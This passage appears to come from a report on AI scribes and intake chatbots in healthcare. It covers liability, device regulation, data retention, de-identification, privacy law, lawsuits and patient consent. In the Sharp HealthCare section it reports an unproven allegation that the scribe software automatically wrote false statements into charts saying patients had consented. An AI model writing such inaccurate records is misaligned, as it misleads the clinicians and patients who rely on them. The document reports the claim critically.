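It is less clear who pays compensation when a wrong note harms a patient. NHS England calls the question "complex and largely uncharted" because courts have decided few cases. A hospital or practice owes its patients a duty of care that it can't pass on. It may have to pay for harm that the supplier's contract or insurance doesn't cover, even if the software caused the error. Before they buy the software, organisations should therefore have a lawyer read the contract, and should agree in writing with the supplier what the supplier will pay for.

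### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Regulators mostly look at what a scribe is for. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medical devices, sets out the rules for Great Britain in its *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026).

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises the conversation for a clinician to review | No |
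| Drafts a letter, or suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation | No |
| Summarises the conversation, but also offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Decides which tests the patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval | Yes |

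Two identical products can therefore differ in status because they are advertised differently. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help a manufacturer that makes medical claims elsewhere. New features can also change a product's status. A scribe may become a medical device if it starts to recommend treatments, as Heidi's announced add-on is meant to do.

The July guidance replaced a stricter approach. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join NHS England's list. The Ontario audit had praised that requirement two months earlier.

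The college objects that a scribe not only transcribes but also selects what is important enough to include, which can influence a later diagnosis. The college also expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints from doctors and patient advocates that doctors have no training in judging how accurate these products are.

The objection about influence is strong, because a summary that omits an ulcer can affect treatment as much as a bad recommendation can. But the old rule offered less protection than it might seem, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. The loss of oversight after the sale may matter more, since manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the regulator. NHS safety standards still apply to scribes that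 aren't devices, but clinics will have to rely more on their own audits and on the terms they negotiate with suppliers.

Other countries have similar rules for when a scribe counts as a medical device, or have yet to decide. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator doesn't treat a scribe as a device if it only transcribes, but does if it produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician never stated. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI in August 2026 and took comments until October 19.

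## Protecting recordings, transcripts and records

An AI scribe usually sends the recording of a visit to computers outside the clinic, and an intake chatbot does the same with whatever the patient types. Several companies may handle the data before a note reaches the EHR, and any of them may keep a copy. The clinic's contract with its supplier largely determines who may read those copies and how long they are kept, and patients almost never see that contract.

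### Where one visit's data goes

Suppose the woman with the painful knee tells her doctor about her old ulcer and about driving her husband to dialysis. The scribe's app sends the audio from the doctor's phone to the vendor's servers. The servers produce a transcript and a draft note, then send the draft to the EHR. The law firm Potter Handy filed *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) in April against the Californian health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The complaint describes much the same route for Abridge, the scribe in the Wisconsin trial.

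The data may pass through two more companies, since many vendors rent their servers from a cloud host and some send the transcript to a separate company whose LLM writes the note. Retention periods differ between products, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| Where the data is | Who could read it | How long it may stay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, tablet or chat window | Clinic staff, or anyone who picks up an unlocked device | Until the upload finishes, or longer if it fails | Theft, interception, tracking code on the web page |
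| Scribe or chatbot vendor | Support and quality-control staff | Days to years, depending on the contract | Staff snooping, a breach, use for other purposes |
| Cloud host | The host's engineers, unless the vendor controls the encryption keys | As long as the vendor stores it, plus backups | A wrong setting that leaves the storage open |
| Model provider | Staff who investigate faults or misuse, if the company keeps the text | From no time at all to weeks or more | A breach, use for training |
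| EHR | Clinic staff, other clinicians and the patient | Usually years | Staff snooping, copied errors, use in court |

Vendors often advertise that they encrypt data "in transit and at rest", meaning while it moves between computers and while it is stored. Encryption scrambles the data so that only someone with the key can read it. This protects well against someone who taps the clinic's wifi or steals a disk. But the vendor's software has to decrypt the audio to transcribe it, so encryption doesn't keep the conversation secret from the vendor or from a thief who has an employee's password.

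Early scribes typically sent the recording and the draft to an outside company, where people checked them. Newer products skip this step, though a vendor's staff may still open a recording to investigate a problem. Potter Handy's complaint alleges that people may have access to Abridge recordings for troubleshooting, quality checks and improving the model. The plaintiffs allege this "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand.

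Data can also leak from the web page that hosts an intake chatbot. Many websites contain tracking code, which reports visitors' activity to companies such as Google and Meta. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a case accusing Veradigm, a health technology company, of passing patients' health information to Google from its patient portal. The judge found the claims plausible, which doesn't prove them. Washington State's Supreme Court, however, decided that the state's privacy act does not stop Seattle Children's Hospital from using Meta's tracking tool on its public website, according to Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*.

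The two cases involve different laws and different kinds of web page. Patients log in to a portal under their own names, whereas anyone can browse a public site. Whatever the local law, a clinic has little reason to allow advertising companies' code on a page where patients describe their symptoms.

### Former staff and unapproved tools

Data can reach the wrong people without hacking. In September 2024, an AI transcription tool recorded patients' information at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the tool was not on any approved list, and the person who had used it no longer worked at the hospital.

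To prevent this breach, the hospital would have had to block unapproved recording tools and remove people from meetings and mailing lists when they left. Better vetting of approved scribes would not have prevented it. Meetings deserve as much care as visits because staff may discuss dozens of patients who aren't there to object. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article on the legal side of scribes, describes staff starting a recording at the beginning of a visit or meeting.

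Approving a safe tool doesn't ensure that people use it. The Ontario audit also found that Microsoft Copilot Chat, the one generative AI site approved for the province's civil servants, accounted for only 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025. Even Copilot could lose its data protection if staff opened it in a different browser without logging in to their work account. In a clinic, a receptionist who pastes a referral letter into a free chatbot takes the same kind of risk.

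### Using patients' data to improve the product

Secondary use means using patient data for something other than that patient's care. A vendor might listen to recordings to learn why its scribe gets drug names wrong, or train a new model on thousands of transcripts.

There is a reasonable case for letting vendors train models on recordings of consultations, because scribes can do worse with some accents and developers may need recordings of people with those accents to fix the problem. But the patient came for treatment, and she can't easily take her data back. Deleting a recording does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Training on real consultations doesn't guarantee a better product either, as PreA's developers found. Vendors can also record actors or volunteers who have agreed to it.

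WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports that a mother, identified as Jane Doe, is suing the Ohio hospital, alleging that it used Abridge's AI tool to record her two children's visits without meaningful informed consent. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the suit also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. The children's care had included mental health services. The mother wants the court to stop the hospital from using the tool and to award damages.

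The hospital says it strongly disputes the allegations and complies with HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), the main US law on health privacy. The case became public only in late November 2026, and none of these claims is a court finding. Van Alstin writes that the case already has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that it was filed, and judges usually decide later whether a plaintiff can represent a whole group.

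The contract should show whether Abridge was allowed to use the recordings for its own purposes, and the company's records should show whether it did. It would also matter whether Abridge had first removed anything that could identify the children.

Several similar cases are under way. *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (Sisson) reports on a suit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, and *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on one in Pennsylvania. Outside medicine, *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* (Ruehr) mentions litigation over claims that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations. In *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, lawyers Bleicher and Landis (2026) describe a continuing series of claims against voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.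 The number of lawsuits is good evidence that buyers face a legal risk, but not that the vendors did what the plaintiffs allege.

### Why removing names is not enough

A vendor may promise to train only on de-identified data, which has been stripped of details that could link it to a person. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the clinic or vendor removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, exact dates and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small and documents why.

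Safe Harbor suits a table, in which the names are all in one column. In a conversation, an identifying detail can turn up anywhere and may not be on the list at all. Suppose a transcript with all 18 kinds of identifier removed still shows that a 58-year-old woman with a bad knee drives her husband to dialysis. Someone at the vendor knows that it came from a practice with 40,000 patients. If half of them are women, one in 80 of the women is 58, and one in 500 women of that age has a husband on dialysis, the number of patients one would expect to fit is

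40,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/500 = 0.5.

The proportions are invented, but with an expected number that low, she is probably the only person who matches, and her ulcer narrows the search further. A neighbour who read the transcript would recognise her without needing these figures.

Software can remove identifiers automatically, but even a small failure rate can leave identifiers in many transcripts. If a transcript contains ten identifiers and the software catches each one 99% of the time, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The Californian pilot described earlier produced 7,545 notes, and at that rate more than 700 of their transcripts would still contain at least one identifier.

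When patients talk freely, they also reveal information about other people. The woman's husband hasn't agreed to anything, but his kidney disease is on the recording. The problem is even bigger in therapy, where patients talk at length about their families. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations.

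Recordings are harder to de-identify than transcripts because the voice itself can identify the speaker. Even with the names cut out, someone with another recording of the same patient, such as a voicemail or an online video, may be able to match the two. Distorting the voice might help, but could also remove the accent or slurred speech that the developer wanted the software to handle.

HIPAA's list of identifiers includes voice prints, which are measurements that identify a speaker, but it can be unclear when an ordinary recording counts as one. In a case unrelated to health care, a federal judge let a claim go forward that Meta had illegally collected voice prints. It was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that could identify the speaker, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. Clinics would be wise to treat every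 recording of a patient's voice as identifiable.

The Boston study of AMIE shows how much work careful de-identification takes. Brodeur and colleagues kept the chat transcripts temporarily in the hospital's secure cloud storage. A member of the hospital's team removed the protected information from each transcript by hand, following the Safe Harbor rules. Another researcher, with ties to both the hospital and Google, checked the de-identified transcripts before they went to Google for analysis.

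If the removal took 15 minutes per transcript and the check took 10, the study's 100 transcripts would need about 42 hours. The 7,545 visits in the Californian pilot would need more than 3,100 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Vendors that handle millions of visits can therefore hardly avoid relying on software. A buyer should ask how often that software misses something.

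Even this careful process protected patients' privacy only in the later analysis. AMIE had to process patients' original words to answer them, and the supervising doctor saw them too. De-identification can limit what happens to a conversation afterwards, but any chatbot or scribe must first receive the original.

### What the law requires

HIPAA covers most American doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and the companies that handle patient data for them, which it calls business associates. Before a scribe vendor receives recordings, the clinic must sign a business associate agreement that sets out what the vendor may do with the recordings. The vendor needs similar agreements with its subcontractors, such as the cloud host. Both the clinic and the vendor must analyse the security risks and protect the data against them.

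Buyers can easily overlook a clause that lets the vendor de-identify the data. HIPAA allows the vendor to do this if the agreement permits it, and properly de-identified data is no longer subject to HIPAA. A contract that bars the vendor from training on "patient information" may therefore still allow it to train on de-identified transcripts.

Patients can complain to the government about a HIPAA violation but can't sue under HIPAA itself, so plaintiffs use other laws. Potter Handy's complaint cites damages of $1,000 per person under California's medical confidentiality law, $5,000 per violation under its recording law and up to $10,000 under the federal Wiretap Act. If a court found one violation of the recording law for each of 10,000 patients, the damages would come to $50 million. The law firm Alston & Bird says plaintiffs have used such sums to obtain settlements over website tracking,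 and warns that HIPAA is "not a complete shield". The complaint's claims have not yet been proven.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use health data only on certain grounds, such as providing care. The clinic is normally the controller, which decides what the data is for, and the vendor is a processor, which may act only on the clinic's instructions. A vendor that trains its own product on the recordings decides for itself what they are for, so it needs its own legal basis. An organisation that replaces patients' names with code numbers still has these duties if it can trace the codes back to the patients. The UK has kept very similar rules since leaving the EU, and its 2025 reforms left these duties in place.

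Controllers in the EU and UK must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before they process data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes what data the tool collects and why, who receives the data, how the tool could harm patients and how the clinic will reduce that harm. A hospital that plans to record thousands of consultations will almost certainly need one. A vendor can supply much of the text, but it doesn't know, for example, that patients in one clinic talk to the doctor behind a curtain.

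Canada's rules on health records are mostly provincial. Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) makes clinics and hospitals responsible for their patients' information even when a supplier handles it. Alberta and Quebec require an impact assessment before a health organisation introduces an AI system for consultations.

| | United States (HIPAA) | EU and UK (GDPR and UK GDPR) | Ontario (PHIPA) |
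|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the supplier | Business associate agreement | Processor contract | May use the data only as needed to provide the service |
| Whom the clinic must tell after a breach | Patients and the government | The regulator, and patients if the risk to them is high | Patients, and the privacy commissioner in more serious cases |
| How soon | Patients within 60 days of discovery | The regulator within 72 hours where possible, patients without undue delay | Patients at the first reasonable opportunity |

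There are exceptions to each of these rules, and a clinic should get local advice before it signs a contract.

### When patients use their own chatbot

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. When a clinic offers an intake chatbot, the company behind it is normally a business associate, so HIPAA applies to it. HIPAA usually doesn't apply if a patient types the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot at home, because the company isn't working for her doctor or insurer. If the Turkish patient who uploaded her biopsy report to a chatbot had done so in the United States, HIPAA would not have protected that copy, though the hospital would still have had to protect the original.

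Other laws may help her. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and some states, including Washington, have passed laws on health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. In the EU and UK, data protection law covers health data in general, so it applies to the chatbot company. Ontario's health privacy law mainly covers health care providers and those who work for them, so a chatbot company would more likely come under Canada's general privacy law for businesses.

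A patient can reduce the risk by leaving out her name, date of birth and record number, and covering them on any report she uploads. She should also check whether the company trains on her conversations and turn that off if she can. But she shouldn't leave out her ulcer, because the chatbot needs that information to give safe advice.

The rules are stricter for doctors. An American doctor who pastes a note that could identify a patient into a consumer chatbot is disclosing it to a company that has no agreement with the clinic. This disclosure can be a reportable breach even if nobody misuses the note.

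### Whether patients can get the recording

A court ruled that a patient had no right to the recording of her visit, in one of the first US decisions on the question. Gail Raphael wanted the recording of a 2026 video visit at the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. Her doctor had withdrawn from her care at the end of the visit. Henry describes the case in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, written for the American Medical Association, which supported the clinic in court.

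State law lets patients see their recorded health information unless it is used solely for certain purposes, including administration. On August 7, a judge ruled that helping a doctor write the note was an administrative purpose, so the recording was exempt.

The AMA and two Washington medical associations compared scribe recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that only the final note contains the doctor's professional judgment. The comparison fits the software's draft well but the recording less well, because the recording also contains what the patient said. A patient may want the recording because she thinks the note is wrong.

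The ruling may have little influence elsewhere because it came from a trial court applying one state's law. It also didn't decide whether a patient who sues for malpractice could obtain a recording as evidence. The exception covers only information used "solely" for the listed purposes, so a clinic that lets its vendor train AI on recordings might find it harder to rely on the exception. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests more such disputes could follow. In the EU and UK, a recording of a patient is her personal data, so she can normally ask for a copy while it still exists.

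### Deleting the recording or keeping it

The main argument for deleting recordings quickly is that it limits how many a thief can steal. In a practice with ten doctors, each might record 20 visits a day. If the vendor deletes each recording on the day of the visit, a thief will find at most 200. The thief will find about 4,200 if the vendor keeps recordings for 30 days (about 21 working days), and 44,000 if it keeps them for a year (220 working days).

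The same goes for transcripts, which contain nearly everything that was sensitive in the audio. A vendor that deletes the audio at once but keeps transcripts for years reduces the risk much less than buyers may assume from its marketing.

A patient may not be able to have a recording deleted early. The man suing Sharp HealthCare says he learned that his recording would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could delete it sooner, according to *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a web page by the company Glacis. This is an allegation reported by a weak source, but a clinic should find out how long its own recordings are kept, and whether they can be deleted sooner, before a patient asks.

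On the other hand, a recording may be the only proof of an error. Suppose the woman with the painful knee did mention her ulcer, the note says "no history of ulcers", and she later has a serious bleed. Without the recording, she has only her memory to dispute a signed record. The recording could also protect a doctor who asked about ulcers and was told no. Clinics also need some recordings or transcripts to check how often their scribe leaves things out.

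A reasonable compromise is to keep recordings for two to four weeks, if patients can read their notes and object within that time. The clinic could keep a small random sample longer for audits only, and let very few people open it. If a patient disputes a note or makes a complaint, the clinic should make sure at once that the recording isn't deleted, since destroying it could look like hiding evidence and may be unlawful. For therapy sessions, a shorter period may be better because a leak could do so much harm.

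This compromise is fair only if patients can use the recordings too. If a clinic keeps recordings to defend itself but refuses to give patients copies, as the Washington ruling allows, patients bear the privacy risk while the clinic gets most of the benefit.

### What to ask for before buying

Ontario's purchasing agency asked scribe vendors for evidence of good security but approved many that didn't supply it. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no independent security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. All 20 had declared that they had the necessary documents. The agency accepted without checking the vendors' claims that they processed and stored the data in Canada. It set no minimum score for system security or accuracy.

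The agency couldn't tell which of these vendors were secure, though the Auditor General of Ontario did not find that any had leaked data. The agency has since agreed to collect independent reports from all its scribe vendors every year.

Buyers should ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report or certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's security measures worked over a period of time. Someone has to read the report, because it may list failures or leave out the AI system. In Ontario, the reviewers checked whether the reports arrived on time and noted any failures, but did not check whether the reports covered the risks of AI.

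A small practice may be unable to change a vendor's standard contract, but it can compare contracts on the following terms and reject the worst.

| Subject | What the contract should include |
|---|---|
| Companies and places | The name of every company that receives the data, what each one gets and in which country, with notice before any change |
| Secondary use | No training or product development with recordings, transcripts or notes, including de-identified ones, unless the clinic agrees separately |
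| Retention | A deletion date for audio, transcripts, drafts and backups, and a way to delete or preserve a single visit |
| Staff access | Who may open a recording and why, with a log that the clinic can see |
| Breaches | Notice to the clinic within a day or two, and payment of the clinic's costs if the vendor is at fault |
| Legal demands | Notice to the clinic, where the law allows, if a court or the police ask for its data |
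| End of the contract | Return or deletion of everything, including after a sale or bankruptcy |

Storing data in the buyer's own country helps, but that doesn't determine which courts can demand the data. American courts can order a US company to hand over data it controls abroad.

The clinic can check some of these promises itself, using an invented patient.

1. Record a staged visit that includes an unusual made-up phrase, such as the name of a pet. Then search for the phrase in the phone, the vendor's system, the EHR and staff email to see where copies end up.
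2. Ask the vendor for the access log for that visit, and check that it shows everyone who opened the recording.
3. Ask the vendor to delete the visit, then search again. Record a second visit, wait until the normal retention period has passed and ask the vendor to retrieve it. It should be unable to.
4. Close a test employee's account and check that it no longer receives notes or joins meetings. This is the test that matters most for preventing a breach like the one in Ontario.
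5. Have a technician check whether the intake page sends anything to advertising or analytics companies while someone types in the chat.
6. Give the vendor's de-identification software a staged transcript with names, dates, a nickname and a rare family detail, and count what it misses.

A clinic can't see every copy on a vendor's servers, so passing these tests doesn't prove that the vendor keeps its promises. But a failed test identifies a specific fault for the vendor to fix before any real patient's conversation is at risk.

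## Telling patients and asking their consent

A clinic with a good vendor contract still has to decide what to tell patients about its AI tools and whether to ask their permission. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) found that 82% of patients agreed to an AI scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55% after a fuller one.

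### The four elements of consent

Informed consent has four elements. Disclosure means telling the patient what she needs to know to decide, and comprehension means that she understands it. Voluntary choice means that she can refuse without pressure or penalty. Authorisation is the permission itself, spoken or written, and is all that a patient gives when she signs a form without reading it.

| Element | Intake chatbot | Decision tool | Scribe |
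|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She is talking to software, and the clinic says who will read her answers and when | The estimate comes from AI, and the doctor says what it leaves out | It records the whole conversation and drafts the note, and an outside company receives the recording |
| Comprehension | She knows to phone if a symptom is urgent | She can say what the figure means for people like her | She realises that her remarks about her husband are on the recording too |
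| Voluntary choice | A member of staff can take her history instead | She can decide without the estimate | She gets the same care if she says no |
| Authorisation | She agrees before the first question | She agrees to enter her data or go through the report | She says yes before the recording starts |

Patients using a chatbot may wrongly assume that a nurse is also reading the conversation. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that most of the US chatbot laws passed this year require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI. When a doctor uses a decision tool, the patient still has to consent to the treatment, but many countries have not settled whether the doctor must also mention that AI helped to choose it.

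Clinics that use an AI scribe often tell patients only about the recording. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, point out that the same software may also propose diagnoses and treatment plans. In psychiatry it may even fill in the mental status examination, which includes observations an audio recording can't capture, such as the patient's movements and eye contact. A patient who agrees to a recording "to assist with documentation" has not clearly agreed to these other uses. In the study by Lawrence and colleagues, 63% of patients were comfortable with AI for routine notes, but only 43% for help with treatment plans and 30% for help with diagnosis.

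### The New York consent study

Between March and December 2024, Lawrence and colleagues contacted 34 clinicians who had tried a scribe in an early pilot at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York City. The researchers watched 18 of them, mostly primary care doctors, ask patients for consent, and interviewed them afterwards. Separately, 103 of the health system's patients who said they had already experienced a scribe were paid $30 each to complete an hour-long survey through a research app.

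The brief explanation gave only basic information, and 84 of the 103 patients agreed to the scribe. The fuller version described the AI features, how the data would be stored and which companies were involved, and 57 agreed, a net drop of 27, or about a third of those who had first said yes. Because the fuller version added all these details together, we can't tell which of them put people off. The patients were answering a survey, and more of them might have said yes to a doctor who was waiting to start.

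Patients most wanted to know who could access the recordings, and 98% called this important or very important. Almost as many (96%) said the same about how the clinic would use the audio and where it would go. Most (78%) also wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

Of the 103 patients, 77 (75%) were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 (59%) did not want the vendor to have their data, so at least 35 held both views. Doctors cannot use most commercial scribes without giving the vendor patients' data, because the vendor's computers process the recording. Many patients who are comfortable with a scribe may not understand how it works.

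Patients and clinicians disagreed among themselves about who should ask for consent, and when. Some patients wanted the doctor to ask before the examination, while one suggested the front desk, so that nobody would feel pressured. Some clinicians wanted to ask just before pressing the record button, because anything else "feels sneaky". Others preferred check-in, partly to save time, and one suggested that patients would not want to "say no to their doctor to their face".

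Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking for consent in two steps. The clinic sends the details before the visit, and the clinician confirms the patient's answer in the room. A UC Davis Health survey also supports using more than one channel. Of the patients surveyed, 57% preferred to hear about the AI scribe face to face, and 45% accepted an email (Baum, 2026, *Patient perspective on AI scribes*).

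The New York patients were an unusual group. Their average age was 37, more than 80% had a college degree, and all took part in English. Older or less educated patients might want different information, or want it explained differently.

### Signs, forms and spoken questions

Lawrence and colleagues also looked at what health care organisations have published about their own practice. In these accounts, the clinician most often asks for consent aloud at the visit. Written forms are the second most common method.

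| Method | What patients learn | Clinician's time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the wall | Little, and only if they read it | None | Under 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, where patients got a standard notice such as a sign or a spoken explanation |
| Clause in the intake form | Little, since some people agree without reading | None | No figure |
| Spoken question at each visit | Depends on the explanation, but they can ask questions | About 35 seconds | 18% after a brief explanation and 45% after a fuller one, in the New York survey |
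| Signed form | Potentially the most, if someone goes through it with them | Probably a few minutes | No figure |

The 35 seconds is the estimated time to read the 87-word script in the California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) at 150 words a minute.

Kaiser's figure covers more than 2.5 million uses of its scribe, so refusals are rare there. But the figure doesn't show that patients understood what they were accepting. A patient who never notices a sign can't refuse, and the figure doesn't separate patients informed by a sign from those who were told in person. A clinic can check whether its way of telling patients works by asking a few of them after their visits whether the doctor recorded them and where the recording went.

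### What the law requires in the United States

American states are either one-party, where a conversation can be recorded if one person in it consents, or all-party, where everyone must consent. *All about AI scribes*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, counts more than a dozen all-party states.

The one-party rule gives patients very little protection from a scribe because the doctor can be the one party who consents. CHCANYS (2026), an association of community health centres in New York State, suggests that clinicians could give blanket consent for all their visits at an annual training session. That would satisfy New York's eavesdropping law without anyone asking a patient. California is an all-party state, and the California Telehealth Resource Center tells clinicians to get explicit consent before every recorded visit. It considers spoken consent sufficient, but not a sign. For a video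 call between two states, following the stricter rule is safer.

Several states have recently added rules on AI itself.

| State | What the clinician must do | Which visits | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Tell the patient aloud before recording | All licensed health professions | August 1, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Tell the patient, and check the note afterwards | All visits that AI documents | June 2026 |
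| Colorado | Explain the AI's purpose in writing and get written consent | Therapy | August 12, 2026 |
| Maine | Explain in writing how the tool stores, trains on and deletes session data, and get consent | Therapy | July 29, 2026 |

The first two laws require disclosure but not consent. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* explains that the original bill would have required clinicians to get the patient's agreement and to continue without the AI if the patient declined, but that legislators removed both requirements.

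The operative section of Rhode Island's law on disclosing AI use, which Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) prints in full, contains no option for patients to opt out. However, the law's Senate sponsor says in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients will "have the option to opt-out".

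Rhode Island also passed a separate law on AI in therapy, and lawyers describe its scope differently. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that therapists need written consent for AI support tools in general when they record a session. Manatt Health describes the rule as covering tools that simulate emotional attachment or act as companions, which would exclude an ordinary scribe. A therapist can avoid the question by getting written consent.

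Texas requires physicians to disclose their use of AI more generally. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* gives sample wording for disclosing AI scribes.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

UK data protection law doesn't normally require a patient's consent for a scribe, because a clinic can rely on its need to provide care. NHS England still expects clinicians to tell patients about the scribe and let them object.

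Canada's Criminal Code follows a one-party rule, so a doctor can lawfully record a conversation they take part in. Health privacy laws and professional duties add further requirements. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal disputes, advises them to get the patient's consent and note it in the record.

Australia's recording laws differ between states and territories. Ahpra, the national agency that regulates health professionals, tells them to get informed consent before using a scribe and warns that recording a private consultation without it may be a crime. Australia's approach is the closest of the three countries' to California's.

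### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Jose Saucedo saw a doctor at one of Sharp HealthCare's San Diego clinics in July 2025 and later learned from his medical notes that the visit had been recorded. The clinic had used Abridge, an AI scribe. Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court on November 26, 2025, according to *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*.

De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports Saucedo's allegation that nobody told him about the recording or gave him a chance to refuse. According to the lawsuit, Abridge also automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this never happened. By the lawsuit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Saucedo wants damages,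 corrected records and a court order against using the tool without proper consent.

Sharp has declined to comment on the case. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. The court's docket would show whether the case has progressed or been settled.

One of Saucedo's legal arguments is that California law requires written authorisation before a clinic shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. The California Telehealth Resource Center says in its guide that spoken consent is enough if the clinic uses the scribe only for documentation. If the court agrees with Saucedo, clinics that followed the guide could also have broken the law.

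If software writes "patient consented" in every note, the sentence is worthless as evidence, and a false record of consent is worse than no record. Clinicians should enter each patient's answer themselves, including when the answer is no.

### Recording mental health visits

A recording of a therapy session can do unusual damage if it reaches an employer or a family court. In June 2026, The Markup reported on therapists at Kaiser Permanente, which began rolling out Abridge in 2024. Kaiser requires clinicians to get consent, but several said the consent process doesn't cover where the recordings go, how long Kaiser keeps them or who has access. They said they couldn't give patients this information because their managers wouldn't provide it.

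Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland, also objects to how clinicians present the tool. Patients often hear that it will reduce their doctor's burnout and give the doctor more time with family, so they may feel guilty about refusing. Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, described an appointment where she was the patient. Her doctor told her the app would be on instead of asking. After a moment she refused. The doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards, and Pacheco later changed doctors.

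Kaiser replied that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent, keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI models. Patients need these details, and Kaiser could easily put them in its consent script.

The report draws on a handful of interviews, and Marcucci-Morris sits on a union bargaining committee. Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* reports that Kaiser's mental health workers in Northern California are negotiating for limits on AI, and that some fear managers will use the time it saves to give them more patients. So the workers have their own reasons to criticise the scribe. Still, Pacheco's experience shows how Kaiser could have a refusal rate below 0.5% even if many more patients would rather not be recorded.

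Recording may also change what patients say. In the New York survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if the doctor used a scribe, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. In therapy, the harm from what patients hold back may outweigh the time the software saves, even if the note records everything they say.

Therapists should also check their software's default settings, because two therapists using the same product could need to tell their patients different things. According to ClearHealthCosts (2026), a therapy product called Note Taker keeps session transcripts for anyone who turned it on from June 16, 2026, unless they opt out, but does not keep them by default for earlier users.

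### Whether to ask every time

Supporters of routine notice can point out that doctors don't ask permission to type or dictate a note. Asking also takes time. Reading California's script to 24 patients a day would take a doctor 14 minutes (24 × 35 seconds), nearly all of the 16 minutes that a scribe saved in the largest study. One New York clinician called consent with an explanation "a waste of time", and another thought the question itself made patients suspicious. Patients who hear the same speech at every visit may also learn to say yes without listening.

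But a scribe keeps a recording of everything the patient says and sends it to a company she didn't choose. She may also reasonably consent at one visit and refuse at the next. The woman with the painful knee might not mind being recorded when she talks about stairs, but object when she wants to talk about drinking. She may not know in January what she will need to discuss in June, and by then the vendor's terms may have changed.

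The case for asking each time is stronger, mainly because most of the burden can be avoided. If the clinic sends the details in advance and explains them fully at the first recorded visit, the doctor can later ask, "Are you still happy for me to record us today?" That takes about five seconds, or two minutes over 24 visits. Routine notice is probably enough for software that only tidies up what the doctor has dictated after the patient leaves, if the law allows it.

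### A consent statement

The statement below is 79 words long and takes about half a minute to say.

| Sentence | Element |
|---|---|
| "I'd like to use an AI tool that records everything we say and drafts my notes." | Disclosure |
| "The recording goes to an outside company, which deletes it after 14 days and doesn't train AI on it." | Disclosure |
| "I check the draft before it goes into your record." | Disclosure |
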